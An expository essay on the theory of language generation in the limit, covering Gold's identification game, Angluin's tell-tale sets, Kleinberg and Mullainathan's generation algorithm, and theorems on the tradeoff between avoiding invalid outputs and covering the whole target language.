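# Is There an Unavoidable Tradeoff Between Never Saying False Things and Covering All Valid Outputs?

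## The question and the learning model behind it

A generative system learns from examples and then produces new items of the same kind, such as sentences, computer programs or statements of fact. Its builders want it to produce only valid outputs and to be capable of producing all of them. Either goal is easy to achieve alone. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, give the example of a language model whose only output is "I am a language model". This model makes no errors but is useless. A system that may output any string of characters covers every valid output, but nearly everything it produces is false or gibberish.

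Can a system that has seen only examples of valid outputs learn to produce every valid output and nothing invalid? If not, which errors or omissions must it accept? In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) posed the problem mathematically, as a tension between validity and breadth. Their learning model comes from a 1967 paper by E. Mark Gold on how a learner could work out a language from examples.

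### Languages, targets and coverage

The theory treats outputs as strings, which are finite sequences of symbols from a fixed alphabet. A *language* is any infinite set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English or the even numbers. Most proofs use numbers because they are easier to handle. The *target* is the language that contains exactly the valid outputs. The learner knows the *candidate collection*, a numbered and possibly infinite list of languages that includes the target. It can check whether a string belongs to any given language on the list, but it cannot check whether a string belongs to the target, because it does not know which language is the target.

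*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) uses a small example in which M_1 is the set of positive whole numbers, M_2 the multiples of 2, M_3 the multiples of 3, and so on. If the target is M_2, the learner might see 6, 2, 14, 6, 8, and so on. These are *positive examples*, meaning they all belong to the target. The whole infinite sequence is an *enumeration*. An adversary chooses the order and may repeat strings, but must show every string in the target at least once.

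*Coverage* is how much of the target a generator produces. If the target is M_2, a generator that outputs only multiples of four makes no errors but misses half of the valid outputs. A generator that outputs every whole number covers the whole target, but half of its possible outputs are invalid. A generator has *full coverage* if it can produce every target string not already among the examples. Producing only a narrow part of the target is called *mode collapse*, a term from earlier work on image-generating networks that kept producing the same few kinds of picture.

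Readers of the theorems can interpret "valid" in different ways. It can mean grammatical, or it can mean factually true. Kalavasis and colleagues take the target to be the facts of the world and call anything outside it a hallucination. Karbasi and colleagues develop this reading by treating each candidate language as a possible "world" and each string as a "statement", with the world determining which statements are accurate. The learner then tries to identify which world it is in from true statements alone. Karbasi and colleagues concede that some real statements are neither clearly accurate nor clearly inaccurate. They think this only strengthens a negative result, since a task that is impossible with clear categories should not get easier with unclear ones. That seems fair for the impossibility theorems, but it doesn't support the positive ones.

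### Gold's game

Gold wanted a precise model of what it means to be "able to speak a language". He started from the observation that speakers cannot write down the full rules of their own language, so a learner has to learn the language from examples (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007, *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*).

The adversary picks a target language from the collection and starts to list its strings one at a time. After each string, the learner names a language from the collection, but gets no feedback on whether the guess is right. The learner succeeds if, after some finite time, it names the target at every step. Gold called this *identification in the limit*. There is no limit on how long the learner can take, and it never has to know that it has succeeded. The same learner must succeed for every language in the collection and every order in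 which the adversary might present the strings.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an easy case with two candidate languages, the set of all strings and the set of all even-length strings. The learner names the even-length language until it sees an odd-length string, then switches permanently to the set of all strings, so it is eventually right in either case. No fixed number of examples guarantees a correct answer, though, because the adversary can always show that many even-length strings before the first odd-length one.

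A hard case is only slightly more complex. It consists of the set Z of all integers and the sets L_i = {−i, −i+1, −i+2, ...} for every integer i. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) uses this family for one of its main proofs. L_0 starts at 0, L_7 starts at −7, and each L_i is contained in the next. If the examples so far are 3, −7, 40 and 0, then L_7, L_8, L_1000 and Z are all *consistent with the sample*, meaning that each contains all of those examples.

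A cautious learner would name the smallest candidate that fits, here L_7. If the target is one of the L_i, this works, because −i eventually appears and the learner is right from then on. If the target is Z, −8 will eventually appear, then some still lower number, and the learner will keep changing its guess forever. A bold learner would name Z from the start, which is correct if the target is Z but wrong at every step if the target is L_7.

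Perhaps some clever mixture of caution and boldness would do better. It would not, and the proof is short. Kleinberg and Mullainathan tell it for arithmetic progressions, and on the integer family it goes like this:

1. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner names L_0. If the learner never does, the adversary just carries on. The sequence is then a complete enumeration of L_0, and the learner has failed on it.
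2. Once the learner has named L_0, the adversary shows −1 and resumes counting upward from where it stopped, until the learner names L_1. Again, a learner that never does so has failed on L_1.
3. The adversary shows −2, waits for L_2, and continues in the same way.

Either the learner gets stuck at some stage and fails on the L_i of that stage, or the stages go on forever. If they do, every integer eventually appears, so the adversary has been enumerating Z, and the learner has given a wrong answer infinitely often. The argument applies to any rule for turning samples into guesses, regardless of the learner's memory or computing power.

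That generality matters because Gold's theorem has long been misread. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) reviews many of the misreadings. Only a collection of languages can be hard to identify, since a learner that always answers "L_5" identifies L_5 perfectly, but some psychologists thought the difficulty came from the complexity of a single language. Others proposed that learners could treat absence as evidence, for example by concluding that the target stops at −7 after a million examples without −8. Johnson replies that the theorem also covers learners that use such a rule. With Z as the target, the adversary holds −8 back until the learner has given up on Z, then does the same with −9.

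Johnson objects instead that a real child does not face an adversary, so a theorem about success in every logically possible order may have no bearing on the normal ones, much as Gödel's incompleteness theorem causes no trouble for pocket calculators. This is a good objection to drawing conclusions about children, but it does not remove the mathematical difficulty. Karbasi and colleagues study a task that they prove equivalent to identification, and they report that their impossibility result also holds when examples arrive at random. The difficulty therefore does not come from the adversarial order, which only makes the proof easier to explain.

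### Tell-tale sets

Dana Angluin found that source in 1980, when she worked out exactly which collections are identifiable. Her condition is that every language L in the collection has a *tell-tale set*, a finite set T of strings from L such that no language in the collection contains T and is a proper subset of L. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (2026) states this as a rule for any L′ in the collection, that if T ⊆ L′ ⊆ L, then L′ = L. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) describes T as a finite "finger-print" of L.

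A learner that uses tell-tales does not name L until all of T has appeared in the sample. The target must then contain T, so it cannot be a smaller language inside L. It could still contain strings that L lacks, but then one of those strings will eventually appear and rule L out. If none ever appears, L is the target. The learner therefore names the first language on the list that is consistent with the sample and whose tell-tale has fully appeared, and it settles on one language after finitely many changes.

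The condition is also necessary. If a learner identifies L, then after some finite sample from L it must keep answering L, whatever further strings of L arrive. Otherwise the adversary could keep making it change its answer forever. The strings in that sample form a tell-tale, because if a smaller candidate L′ contained them all, the learner would keep answering L while the adversary enumerated L′.

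In the integer family, Z has no tell-tale. For any finite set of integers with lowest member m, the language that starts at m contains the whole set and is a proper subset of Z. For {−7, 0, 3, 40}, that language is L_7. Each L_i does have a tell-tale, the single number −i, because any candidate that contains −i also contains every integer above it. Without Z in the collection, the cautious learner identifies all of the infinitely many remaining languages.

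If the learner has to be a computer program, as Gold required, tell-tale sets must exist and the program must be able to access them. Lange and colleagues explain that a procedure that lists the members of each tell-tale is enough, even if it doesn't signal when the list is complete.

### Guesses that are too large

The problem with Z is an example of *overgeneralization*, in which the learner settles on a language that properly contains the target. Positive examples never refute such a guess, because every string the adversary can show comes from the target and therefore also belongs to the larger language. A guess that is too small is eventually refuted when a string outside it appears.

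Because of this asymmetry, a learner can fail if it starts at the top of the list and keeps each candidate until an example contradicts it. If Z stands ahead of L_7 on the list and the target is L_7, the learner never gets past Z. Some linguists have proposed the reverse policy of always guessing the smallest language that fits, but this is the cautious learner again, and it never settles when the target is Z. A program also cannot always avoid overgeneralizing on the way to a correct answer. Lange and colleagues describe a collection that a program can identify, but only if it sometimes abandons guesses that no example has contradicted.

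If a generator outputs whatever its current guess contains, the two kinds of wrong guess have different effects. If it guesses L_7 when the target is Z, all its outputs are valid, but it misses every integer below −7. If it guesses Z when the target is L_7, it covers the whole target but can also produce −8, −9 and infinitely many other invalid numbers, and no example will correct it. Strings labelled as invalid would correct it, and Gold also studied that easier setting.

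### How far the negative result reaches

Gold stated his theorem for a setting in which languages may also be finite. In that setting, no learner can identify a collection that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language. This follows from Angluin's condition, because any finite subset T of the infinite language is itself a candidate that contains T, so the infinite language has no tell-tale. Two such collections are the regular languages, which a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise, and the context-free languages, a larger family that includes nested structures such as balanced brackets. Adding languages to a collection never makes it easier to identify, so any collection that contains an unidentifiable one is also unidentifiable.

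Requiring the languages to be infinite does not prevent the failure. Every language in the integer family is an arithmetic progression, and Charikar and Pabbaraju point out that such progressions are regular languages when the numbers are written in binary. So the failure occurs even among some of the simplest infinite languages in computer science.

Identification succeeds for every finite collection. For each language L, a tell-tale can be formed by taking, for every candidate that is a proper subset of L, one string in L that the candidate lacks. This set is finite because there are finitely many candidates.

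Charikar and Pabbaraju go further and write that identification is intractable for essentially any interesting collection that is not finite. That is too strong. The L_i without Z are a counterexample, and so are the multiples M_1, M_2, M_3 and so on, where the learner only has to name the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen. (Karbasi and colleagues mention that collection in passing as one that fails Angluin's condition. It does not, since the number i alone is a tell-tale for M_i.)

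A less artificial case is Angluin's *pattern languages*, which *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) singles out as an early positive result. A pattern is a template such as 0x1x, and its language contains every string made by replacing each x with the same non-empty string, such as 0010 or 011111. Each string fits only finitely many patterns, because a pattern cannot be longer than the strings it matches, and Angluin proved that any collection with this property is identifiable. If x may also be empty, patterns can be longer than the strings they match, and Lange and colleagues report that the collection is then no longer identifiable for several alphabet sizes.

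More recent work changes what the learner sees or what it must output. One variant surveyed in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* lets the learner answer with a short list of candidates. In another, each example comes with a record of the computation by which a machine accepts it, which makes even the regular and context-free languages identifiable. All of these results concern identifying the target language, which a generator doesn't have to do to produce new strings from it.

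## An algorithm that stops making errors by narrowing its output

A generator can easily handle the family of integer languages on which every learner fails in Gold's game. Suppose the lowest example so far is −7. Every number in L_7 also belongs to L_8, L_9, Z and every other candidate that fits the examples. A generator that outputs unseen numbers above −7 is therefore always right, without having to identify the target.

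Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is possible far beyond this family. For every countable collection of infinite languages, meaning one that fits on a numbered list, some algorithm achieves *generation in the limit*. After some finite time, it outputs only new, valid strings, whatever the target language and the order of the examples. The theorem covers the infinite regular languages and the infinite context-free languages, although no learner can identify either collection.

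A guess that is too small reduces a generator's coverage but causes no errors, so the generator can favor small guesses. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm does roughly this.

In the integer family, some unseen number always belongs to every candidate consistent with the sample. This fails in other collections, such as Kleinberg and Mullainathan's example, where each candidate is an arithmetic progression plus a finite set of arbitrary integers. After the examples 3, 5 and 7, the target might be the odd numbers from 3 upward, but it might also be 3, 5 and 7 together with every integer from 100 upward. So 9 is not a safe output, and for similar reasons neither is any other unseen number. The generator therefore has to risk errors and still eventually stop making them. An arbitrary collection needs a more general rule, but here the generator can add the gap between the two largest numbers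 seen so far to the largest. Once all the extra integers have appeared and the two largest examples come from the progression, the result always lies on the progression too.

### Why the obvious rules fail

The most natural rule is to take the candidates in order and output strings from each one until an example contradicts it. Since the target is at some finite position on the list, it seems the generator must eventually reach it and stay there.

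But like a learner that follows this rule, the generator gets stuck if Z comes before the target L_7, and can then produce invalid numbers forever. Kleinberg and Mullainathan add that the rule could not have worked in general, because a learner could then have used it to identify the target, which Gold had shown to be impossible.

The opposite rule is to output strings from the smallest candidate consistent with the sample, but an infinite collection may not have one. For example, the candidates could be {0, 1, 2, 3, ...}, {0, 2, 3, 4, ...}, {0, 3, 4, 5, ...} and so on. If the sample contains only 0, every candidate is consistent with it, and each contains the next, so none is the smallest.

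### Critical languages

Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this problem by comparing each candidate only with those before it on the list. They call a candidate *critical* at a given step if it is consistent with the sample and lies inside every earlier consistent candidate. The first consistent candidate is always critical, because no consistent candidate comes before it. The critical candidates form a nested chain, with each one inside those before it.

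The target may not be critical at first, because an earlier candidate that lacks some of the target's strings may still fit the examples. But only finitely many candidates come before the target. If one of them lacks a target string, the adversary must eventually show that string, which rules the candidate out. Once all such candidates are ruled out, every earlier candidate that remains contains the target, so the target is critical. It stays critical because no example from the target can contradict it, and no further example can bring back a candidate already ruled out.

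At step t, the algorithm finds the critical languages among the first t candidates and outputs the first unseen string of the last one. If none of the first t candidates fits the examples, it outputs any string. Suppose the target is ninth on the list. The algorithm considers it from step 9 on, and after some step the target is permanently critical. Once both are true, the last critical language is either the target or a language further down the chain, which is contained in the target, so every output is valid.

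Before that point the algorithm can make errors. Suppose the list is Z, L_0, L_1, L_2 and so on, the target is L_7, and the adversary begins with −7. For the first eight steps, Z is the only candidate under consideration that contains −7, so the algorithm may well output −8, which is an error. At step 9 it reaches L_7 and the errors stop, but the algorithm can't tell from the examples that they have stopped.

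The algorithm described so far has to decide whether one infinite language lies inside another, which checking finitely many strings cannot settle in general. A second version avoids this problem by using only *membership queries*, which ask whether a given string belongs to a given candidate, and by comparing candidates only on the first m strings of some fixed ordering. It raises m until it finds an unseen string in the language that currently looks like the last critical one. Raising m can only remove languages from the apparent chain, so the apparent last one changes at most t − 1 times and the search ends. The output is among the m strings already compared, so it belongs to the target as long as the target is in the chain.

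*Language Generation with Replay* (2026) proves that membership queries are not enough if the generator must also name a candidate to generate from. The number of examples that Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm needs can depend on the order in which they appear. Charikar and Pabbaraju found an algorithm that removes this dependence for every countable collection, but it needs more than membership queries.

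### Finite collections and prompts

The general theorem sets no limit on how long the errors can last, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for a finite collection, a fixed number of distinct examples is always enough to end them. For example, two candidates might both contain the numbers 1 to 10, with one continuing with the even numbers from 12 and the other with the odd numbers from 11. If the adversary has shown exactly the numbers 1 to 10, any new output might be wrong. An eleventh distinct example identifies the correct candidate, because it must be a number that only one of them contains.

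Among all groups of candidates that have only finitely many strings in common, let m be the largest number of strings that any group shares. After m + 1 distinct examples, the candidates consistent with the sample share more than m strings, so they must share infinitely many, all of which are safe to output. *Language Generation: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2025) shows that no smaller number works, because the adversary can present exactly the m shared strings, and any new string is then missing from at least one candidate in the group. Identification, by contrast, has no such bound even with two candidates.

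The number of examples needed can be impractically large, even for very simple languages. Arenas and colleagues measure a regular language by the number of states in a machine that recognises it. For k languages over a two-letter alphabet with at most s states each, 2^(s^k) examples always suffice, and some collections need a number that grows almost as fast. With three languages of ten states each, the formula gives 2^1000, a number with 302 digits. For two context-free languages a bound exists, but no program can compute it from the grammars in every case, since such a program could also decide whether any given computation halts. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) gives a smaller bound for regular languages whose machines never return to a state after leaving it. Three such languages with ten states each need at most 2^28 examples,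 or about 268 million.

Users of language models usually supply the beginning of a text, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their theorem to this case. At each step the adversary also gives a *prompt*, and the output must be a new valid string that starts with it. If every candidate language contains arbitrarily long continuations of each prompt, the algorithm barely changes. It searches the last critical language for an unseen string that starts with the prompt, and this works even if no earlier example started that way.

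A weaker condition is that each prompt has at least one new, valid continuation in the target. The last critical language might then contain no suitable string, so the algorithm uses the last critical language that contains one. To find it, the algorithm must determine whether a candidate contains any suitable string, which a program can do for context-free languages.

The fixed bound for finite collections no longer holds when prompts are added. Suppose two candidates both contain every string that starts with *a*, but one also contains the odd-length strings that start with *b* and the other the even-length ones. The adversary can show any number of strings that start with *a* and then give the prompt *b*, so the algorithm has to guess whether the full string should have odd or even length. Butoi and Cotterell prove a bound for finite collections with prompts, but only under an added assumption.

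### How the output narrows

Once the algorithm's working language lies inside the target, the theorem doesn't require it to be a large part of the target. Suppose the list is N, P_1, P_2, P_3 and so on, where N is the set of positive whole numbers and P_n contains the numbers from 1 to n and all multiples of 2^n. P_3, for example, is {1, 2, 3, 8, 16, 24, ...}. The target is N, and the adversary shows 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, with the 1 repeated.

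| Step | Example shown | Last critical language | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | N | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | P_1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | P_2 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | P_3 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | P_4 | 16 |
| 6 | 5 | P_5 | 32 |

When the numbers from 1 to s have appeared, the algorithm is considering N and P_1 to P_s. From s = 3 on, the examples have ruled out P_1 to P_{s−1}. For instance, P_4 is ruled out once 5 appears, because it lacks 5. P_s lies inside N, so it is the last critical language, and its first unseen member is 2^s. No output is wrong, because the target contains every positive number. But the algorithm produces only powers of two, covering 9 of the first thousand numbers and 19 of the first million. It produces at most log₂ x numbers up to any number x, so their share falls towards zero. A variant that never repeats an output does no better.

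Whether the algorithm produces nearly everything or almost nothing depends on the repeated 1, even though the collection and the target stay the same. If the adversary shows 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on without the repeat, from step 3 each new P_n comes under consideration just as the latest example rules it out. The algorithm then goes back to N and outputs every number from 4 upward just before the adversary shows it. The narrowing is a worst case, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan say in the conference version of their paper that its main limitation is its reliance on worst-case guarantees.

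The effect does not depend on a repeated example or on sparse candidates. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses candidates that contain the numbers from 1 to i and every number from 2^i upward. Each candidate lacks only finitely many numbers, yet the algorithm again outputs only powers of two, because the next example always contradicts its working language after a single output. If the examples stopped after 20 and the algorithm kept drawing on its working language, it would go on to produce every number from 2^20 upward with these candidates, but only about one number in a million with P_20. The paper also shows that a slower fixed schedule, such as considering about log t candidates at step t instead of t, does not prevent the problem in general, though later algorithms that adapt their pace to the examples avoid it.

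A target with a tell-tale set avoids this narrowing. Once that set has appeared, no smaller candidate inside the target is consistent with the sample, so the target is itself the last critical language and the algorithm can draw on all of it. Kalavasis and colleagues conclude that the algorithm achieves full coverage for every identifiable collection, without being given any tell-tales. On the list above, {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} is a tell-tale for P_5, but N has none because any finite set of numbers with largest member m also lies inside P_m.

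### The question Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open

Kleinberg and Mullainathan saw two phases in their algorithm's behaviour. Early on, it may generate too broadly and output strings that fit some consistent candidate but not the target, which they compare to hallucination. Later, it keeps shrinking its range to be sure it stays inside the target, which they compare to mode collapse. They also compare the algorithm to people joining a new community, who use its dialect too adventurously at first and become increasingly conservative in what they say over the years.

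In the powers-of-two example, the working language contains a shrinking share of the target, but the successive languages are not nested. P_6 does not lie inside P_5, since it contains 6. The example also has no early phase of errors. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) explains more clearly why the process never ends. The algorithm cannot know when its working language has come to lie inside the target, so it can never safely stop moving down the chain.

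This does not show that a better algorithm would also have to narrow its output. Kleinberg and Mullainathan ended by asking whether any method that generates in the limit must essentially give up breadth.

Later authors have read the question in two ways. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, ask whether an algorithm that eventually outputs only valid strings must lose the ability to generate a broad subset of the target. Their strictest standard of breadth requires every unseen string in the target. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, ask how broadly an algorithm can generate while still guaranteeing that its errors end. Full coverage is impossible for many collections, but such an algorithm can generate a large share of the target for all of them.

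## The case that full coverage forces errors

In 2024, two groups independently proved that for many collections, no generator can both cover the whole target and stop making errors. Kalavasis and colleagues proved this for every collection that a learner cannot identify, but only for generators whose possible outputs a program can check. Charikar and Pabbaraju proved it for all generators, but only on particular collections, including the integer family. Both groups then extended their results to a theorem without either restriction.

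Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm outputs one string per step, which is never enough to cover an infinite language. Both groups therefore consider the generator's *output set* at each step, meaning every string it could produce, however rarely, if the examples stopped there and it went on generating. A generator has *exact coverage* if, from some step on, its output set consists of exactly the target strings not yet among the examples. Including the examples in the set would make no difference, because a program can easily add them or filter them out.

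### The proof on the integer family

In Gold's game on the integer family (Z and the languages L_i, which start at −i), the adversary waited for the learner to name a language. Charikar and Pabbaraju's adversary instead waits until the generator's output set *nearly fits* some L_i, meaning that all but finitely many of its members are in L_i.

Suppose some generator eventually covers the whole target, and its output set eventually contains at most finitely many invalid numbers, whatever the target and the order of the examples. The adversary then proceeds in stages:

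1. It shows 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the output set nearly fits L_0. This must happen at some point. If it never did, the adversary could carry on forever and enumerate L_0, and the output set would contain infinitely many invalid numbers at every step.
2. Say the adversary has reached 50 by then. It now shows −1, followed by 51, 52, 53 and so on, until the output set nearly fits L_1. This must happen too, because the sequence would otherwise enumerate L_1.
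3. It shows −2, resumes counting, waits until the output set nearly fits L_2, and continues in the same way.

Since every stage ends, the adversary eventually lists every integer, so it is enumerating Z. But when the stage for L_7 ends, the output set contains only finitely many numbers below −7, so it omits infinitely many members of Z. Adding the finitely many examples and earlier outputs still leaves infinitely many missing. The same happens at the end of every later stage, so the generator never reaches a step after which it always covers Z, which contradicts the assumption.

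The proof also shows how a generator that meets one goal must fail at the other. If a generator eventually covers Z in every order, some stage must go on forever. When the target is the L_i of that stage, the output set contains infinitely many invalid numbers at every step from then on. If instead the output set eventually nearly fits every L_i, the generator omits infinitely many elements of Z at infinitely many steps. The proof does not show how often the generator would actually produce one of the invalid numbers.

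The omissions need not be permanent. A generator could draw on all of Z whenever the latest example is a new low, and otherwise only on numbers above the lowest example so far. If the target is L_7, the last new low is −7, and the generator has exact coverage from the next step on. If the target is Z, new lows continue to appear, so the generator alternates forever between covering everything and omitting infinitely many numbers.

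As in Gold's game, more computing power or memory would not help, and neither would randomness. Charikar and Pabbaraju consider a randomized generator that, at each late step, only has to meet both requirements with probability above one half. At the end of a late stage, its output set would nearly fit L_i with probability above one half, and would cover the rest of Z with probability above one half. Two events this likely must sometimes happen together, but no output set can both nearly fit L_i and cover the rest of Z, so no such generator exists.

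### Every collection that lacks tell-tale sets

The same argument works beyond the integers, whenever some candidate L has no tell-tale set, meaning that every finite sample from L also fits a smaller candidate inside L. The adversary shows one string of L, picks a smaller candidate that contains it, and shows strings from that candidate until the generator's output set matches the candidate exactly. Then the adversary shows the earliest string of L not yet shown, picks another smaller candidate that contains everything shown so far, and repeats. Over all the stages it enumerates L, but at the end of each stage the output set matches a language that is too small.

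In their later paper, Kalavasis and colleagues prove that this works against any generator, for any collection in which some language has no tell-tale set. If every language in the collection has one, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm already achieves exact coverage. So exact coverage is possible if and only if the collection meets Angluin's condition.

The only fact about exact coverage that the argument uses is that no output set can exactly cover two different languages. It therefore applies to any property that a generator can have for only one candidate language at a time. Kalavasis and colleagues give an example based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. The generator must eventually have lower perplexity on the target language than on any other candidate. This is also impossible unless every language has a tell-tale set, though it sounds much easier than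 covering everything without error.

### Why a covering generator would reveal the target

The first proof by Kalavasis and colleagues used a different argument, which better explains why coverage is so hard. They showed that a learner could use a generator with exact coverage to identify the target, so no such generator can exist if no learner can identify the target.

It is not obvious how the generator would help the learner, since its outputs are valid strings and the adversary already shows the learner every valid string. Drawing the outputs at random from a fixed, simple distribution makes no difference, because Angluin showed in 1988 that random examples of this kind do not make an unidentifiable collection identifiable.

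A learner gets useful information from what the generator cannot output. Suppose the target is L_7 and the generator has exact coverage. Then −8 is neither in the output set nor among the examples, so it must be invalid. A learner that can check this can rule out Z and L_8, whereas no example from L_7 could rule out either one.

The learner puts all possible strings in a fixed order. At step n, it marks each of the first n strings valid if the string is among the examples or in the generator's output set, and invalid otherwise. Among the first n candidates, it then names the earliest one that agrees with all n marks. Once the generator has exact coverage, the marks are correct, so the target agrees with them. Only finitely many wrong candidates come before the target, and each disagrees with the marks on some string. Once the marked strings include one such string for each of these candidates,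 the learner names the target at every step.

With the integers in the order 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on, −7 is the fourteenth and −8 the sixteenth. If the list of candidates is Z, L_0, L_1, L_2 and so on, the mark on −7 rules out L_0 to L_6 and the mark on −8 rules out Z. If the generator has reached exact coverage by step 16, the learner names L_7 from that step on.

This argument requires a procedure that decides, for any string, whether the generator can output it, but not every generator has one. A program might output a certain string only if some other computation halts, and no general method can determine whether it will. Running the generator many times cannot rule out a string either, because the string might still appear later.

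Language models meet the condition because they produce text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To check whether a model can output "the cat sat", one computes the probability that it begins with "the", that "cat" follows, that "sat" comes next, and that it then stops. The model can output the string if and only if none of these probabilities is zero.

Kalavasis and colleagues extend this to any system that builds its text token by token and always finishes computing the next token, including a language model that calls a code interpreter or other models. If the computation uses random bits, it can read only a limited number of them because it always finishes, so the check can go through every combination. The theorem applies as long as a procedure for this check exists, even if nobody carries it out.

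The later theorem does not need the membership condition, but the reduction still shows that a generator must be able to tell valid strings from invalid ones to produce every valid string and nothing else. Positive examples alone may never provide enough information to do this.

### Random examples and learning rates

Kalavasis and colleagues show that if an adversary who controls the order of the examples can make full coverage without errors impossible, it remains impossible when the examples are random. Sorting items into two classes, a more familiar problem, is different, because some sets of classification rules are unlearnable against an adversary but learnable from random data.

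In their statistical version, each example is drawn independently from a fixed probability distribution that gives positive probability to all the strings in the target and only those. The error at sample size n is the probability that, after n examples, the generator's output set differs from the unseen part of the target. A *rate* is a function R(n) that falls to zero as n grows. A generator achieves the rate R if, for every distribution, there are positive constants C and c such that the error is at most C · R(cn). The constants may depend on the distribution, so a rate describes the shape of the learning curve but not the number of examples needed.

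When coverage isn't required, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm achieves the exponential rate e^(−n) on every countable collection, because for each target, the errors end once the sample is long enough and contains a certain finite set of strings. If one of these strings has probability p, the chance that n random examples all miss it is (1 − p)^n, which is about 1 in 23,000 when p is one percent and n is 1,000.

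When exact coverage is required, the achievable error rate depends on whether the collection is identifiable. If it is, some generator achieves a near-exponential rate, meaning e^(−g(n)) for any chosen function g that grows more slowly than n, such as n/log n. The generator can reach e^(−n) if it can also check whether one candidate is contained in another. Apart from trivial cases, no generator does better than e^(−n), even without the coverage requirement. If the collection is not identifiable, then for every generator there is some distribution on which the error does not fall to zero, however many examples arrive. Kalavasis and colleagues first proved this impossibility result only for generators that meet the membership condition, and their later paper outlines how to remove that condition.

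The proof of the negative half also relies on identification. Angluin had shown that, for every learner on an unidentifiable collection, there is some distribution on which it has at least a one-in-three chance of never settling on the right answer. Kalavasis and colleagues strengthened this to at least a one-in-three chance of being wrong infinitely often. If a learner's probability of error fell to zero for every distribution, one could split each sample into batches, run the learner on each batch and take a majority vote. The vote's probability of error would shrink so quickly that its sum over all sample sizes would be finite. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the vote would then be wrong only finitely often with probability 1, which contradicts the strengthened result.

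### Weaker standards of coverage

Exact coverage is a strict standard because omitting a single string violates it. Both groups also studied weaker standards, which are harder to meet than they seem.

*Approximate coverage* allows the output set to omit finitely many target strings, but not to contain any invalid ones. *Exhaustive generation*, from Charikar and Pabbaraju, allows finitely many invalid strings in the output set. It also counts strings the generator has already produced, so the examples, the earlier outputs and the current output set only have to cover the target together. They chose this definition partly because requiring the output set alone to match the target seemed suspiciously close to identification. The integer proof above uses this weaker standard.

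*Unambiguous generation* allows both errors and omissions, as long as the output set is closer to the target than to any other candidate. The distance between two sets is the number of strings that belong to exactly one of them. The maximum distance to the target depends on the collection, but the distance must be finite, because an infinite distance cannot be smaller than any other.

Exhaustive generation and approximate coverage require only a weaker kind of tell-tale. A *weak tell-tale set* for a language L is a finite set T of strings from L such that any candidate that contains T and lies strictly inside L is missing only finitely many strings of L. With an ordinary tell-tale set, no candidate contains T and lies strictly inside L.

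The table gives the condition that Kalavasis and colleagues established for each standard. The last column also requires the generator to be *stable*, meaning that its output set eventually stops changing. The bottom row is a much lower standard, *infinite coverage*, which requires only that the output set be valid and infinite.

| Standard | Invalid strings in the output set | Omitted target strings | What every language needs | What it needs if the generator must be stable |
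|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact coverage | None | None | A tell-tale set | A tell-tale set |
| Unambiguous generation | Finitely many | Finitely many | A tell-tale set | A tell-tale set |
| Approximate coverage | None | Finitely many | A weak tell-tale set | A tell-tale set |
| Exhaustive generation | Finitely many | None, counting earlier outputs | A weak tell-tale set | A weak tell-tale set |
| Infinite coverage | None | Any number | Nothing | Unknown, but some collections fail |

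Unambiguous generation is possible under the same condition as exact coverage, though it looks far easier. An output set cannot be closest to two different languages, so the adversary's strategy against exact coverage works here unchanged. The strategy fails against approximate coverage when a smaller candidate language lacks only finitely many strings of the target, because one output set can then approximately cover both.

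The integer family fails even the weak condition, because every L_i lacks infinitely many members of Z. Tolerating any finite number of errors and omissions therefore doesn't help, either for this family or for the collection of all regular languages, which includes it.

Where weak tell-tale sets exist, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm achieves approximate coverage if it draws from all of its working language. Once the target's weak tell-tale has appeared and the target is permanently in the chain of critical languages, the last language in the chain contains that set and lies inside the target, so it is missing at most finitely many of the target's strings. The algorithm must be able to check whether one candidate lies inside another, but it can work without information about which condition its collection meets. This is useful because Kalavasis and colleagues know of no way to test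 whether a collection is identifiable without such extra powers. The algorithm achieves exact coverage with tell-tale sets, approximate coverage with weak ones and infinite coverage otherwise.

Approximate coverage can still look poor in practice because it describes what a generator could output at each step rather than what it does output. In Cai and colleagues' powers-of-two example, the algorithm's working language always approximately covers the target.

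### A family that separates the standards

Charikar and Pabbaraju separate exhaustive generation from exact coverage with a second family, containing Z and, for each integer i, the set of all integers except i. Z has no tell-tale set in this family, because any finite set of integers leaves out some i and therefore also fits the candidate that lacks only i. But any finite set is a weak tell-tale, because every candidate lacks at most one integer.

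Exhaustive generation is very easy on this family. The generator can ignore the examples and output 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on, which eventually produces every valid number. If the target is Z, it never makes an error. If the target is every integer except 5, its only error is outputting 5.

Exact coverage is impossible on the same family. The adversary withholds 0 and shows −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on until the generator covers every integer except 0. It then shows 0, withholds a number it has not yet shown, and continues until the generator covers every integer except that one. Repeating this eventually shows every integer, so the target is Z, but at the end of each stage the generator wrongly excludes one integer. This still fails the definition, but the failure is far milder than on the integer family, where the generator omits infinitely many numbers at a time.

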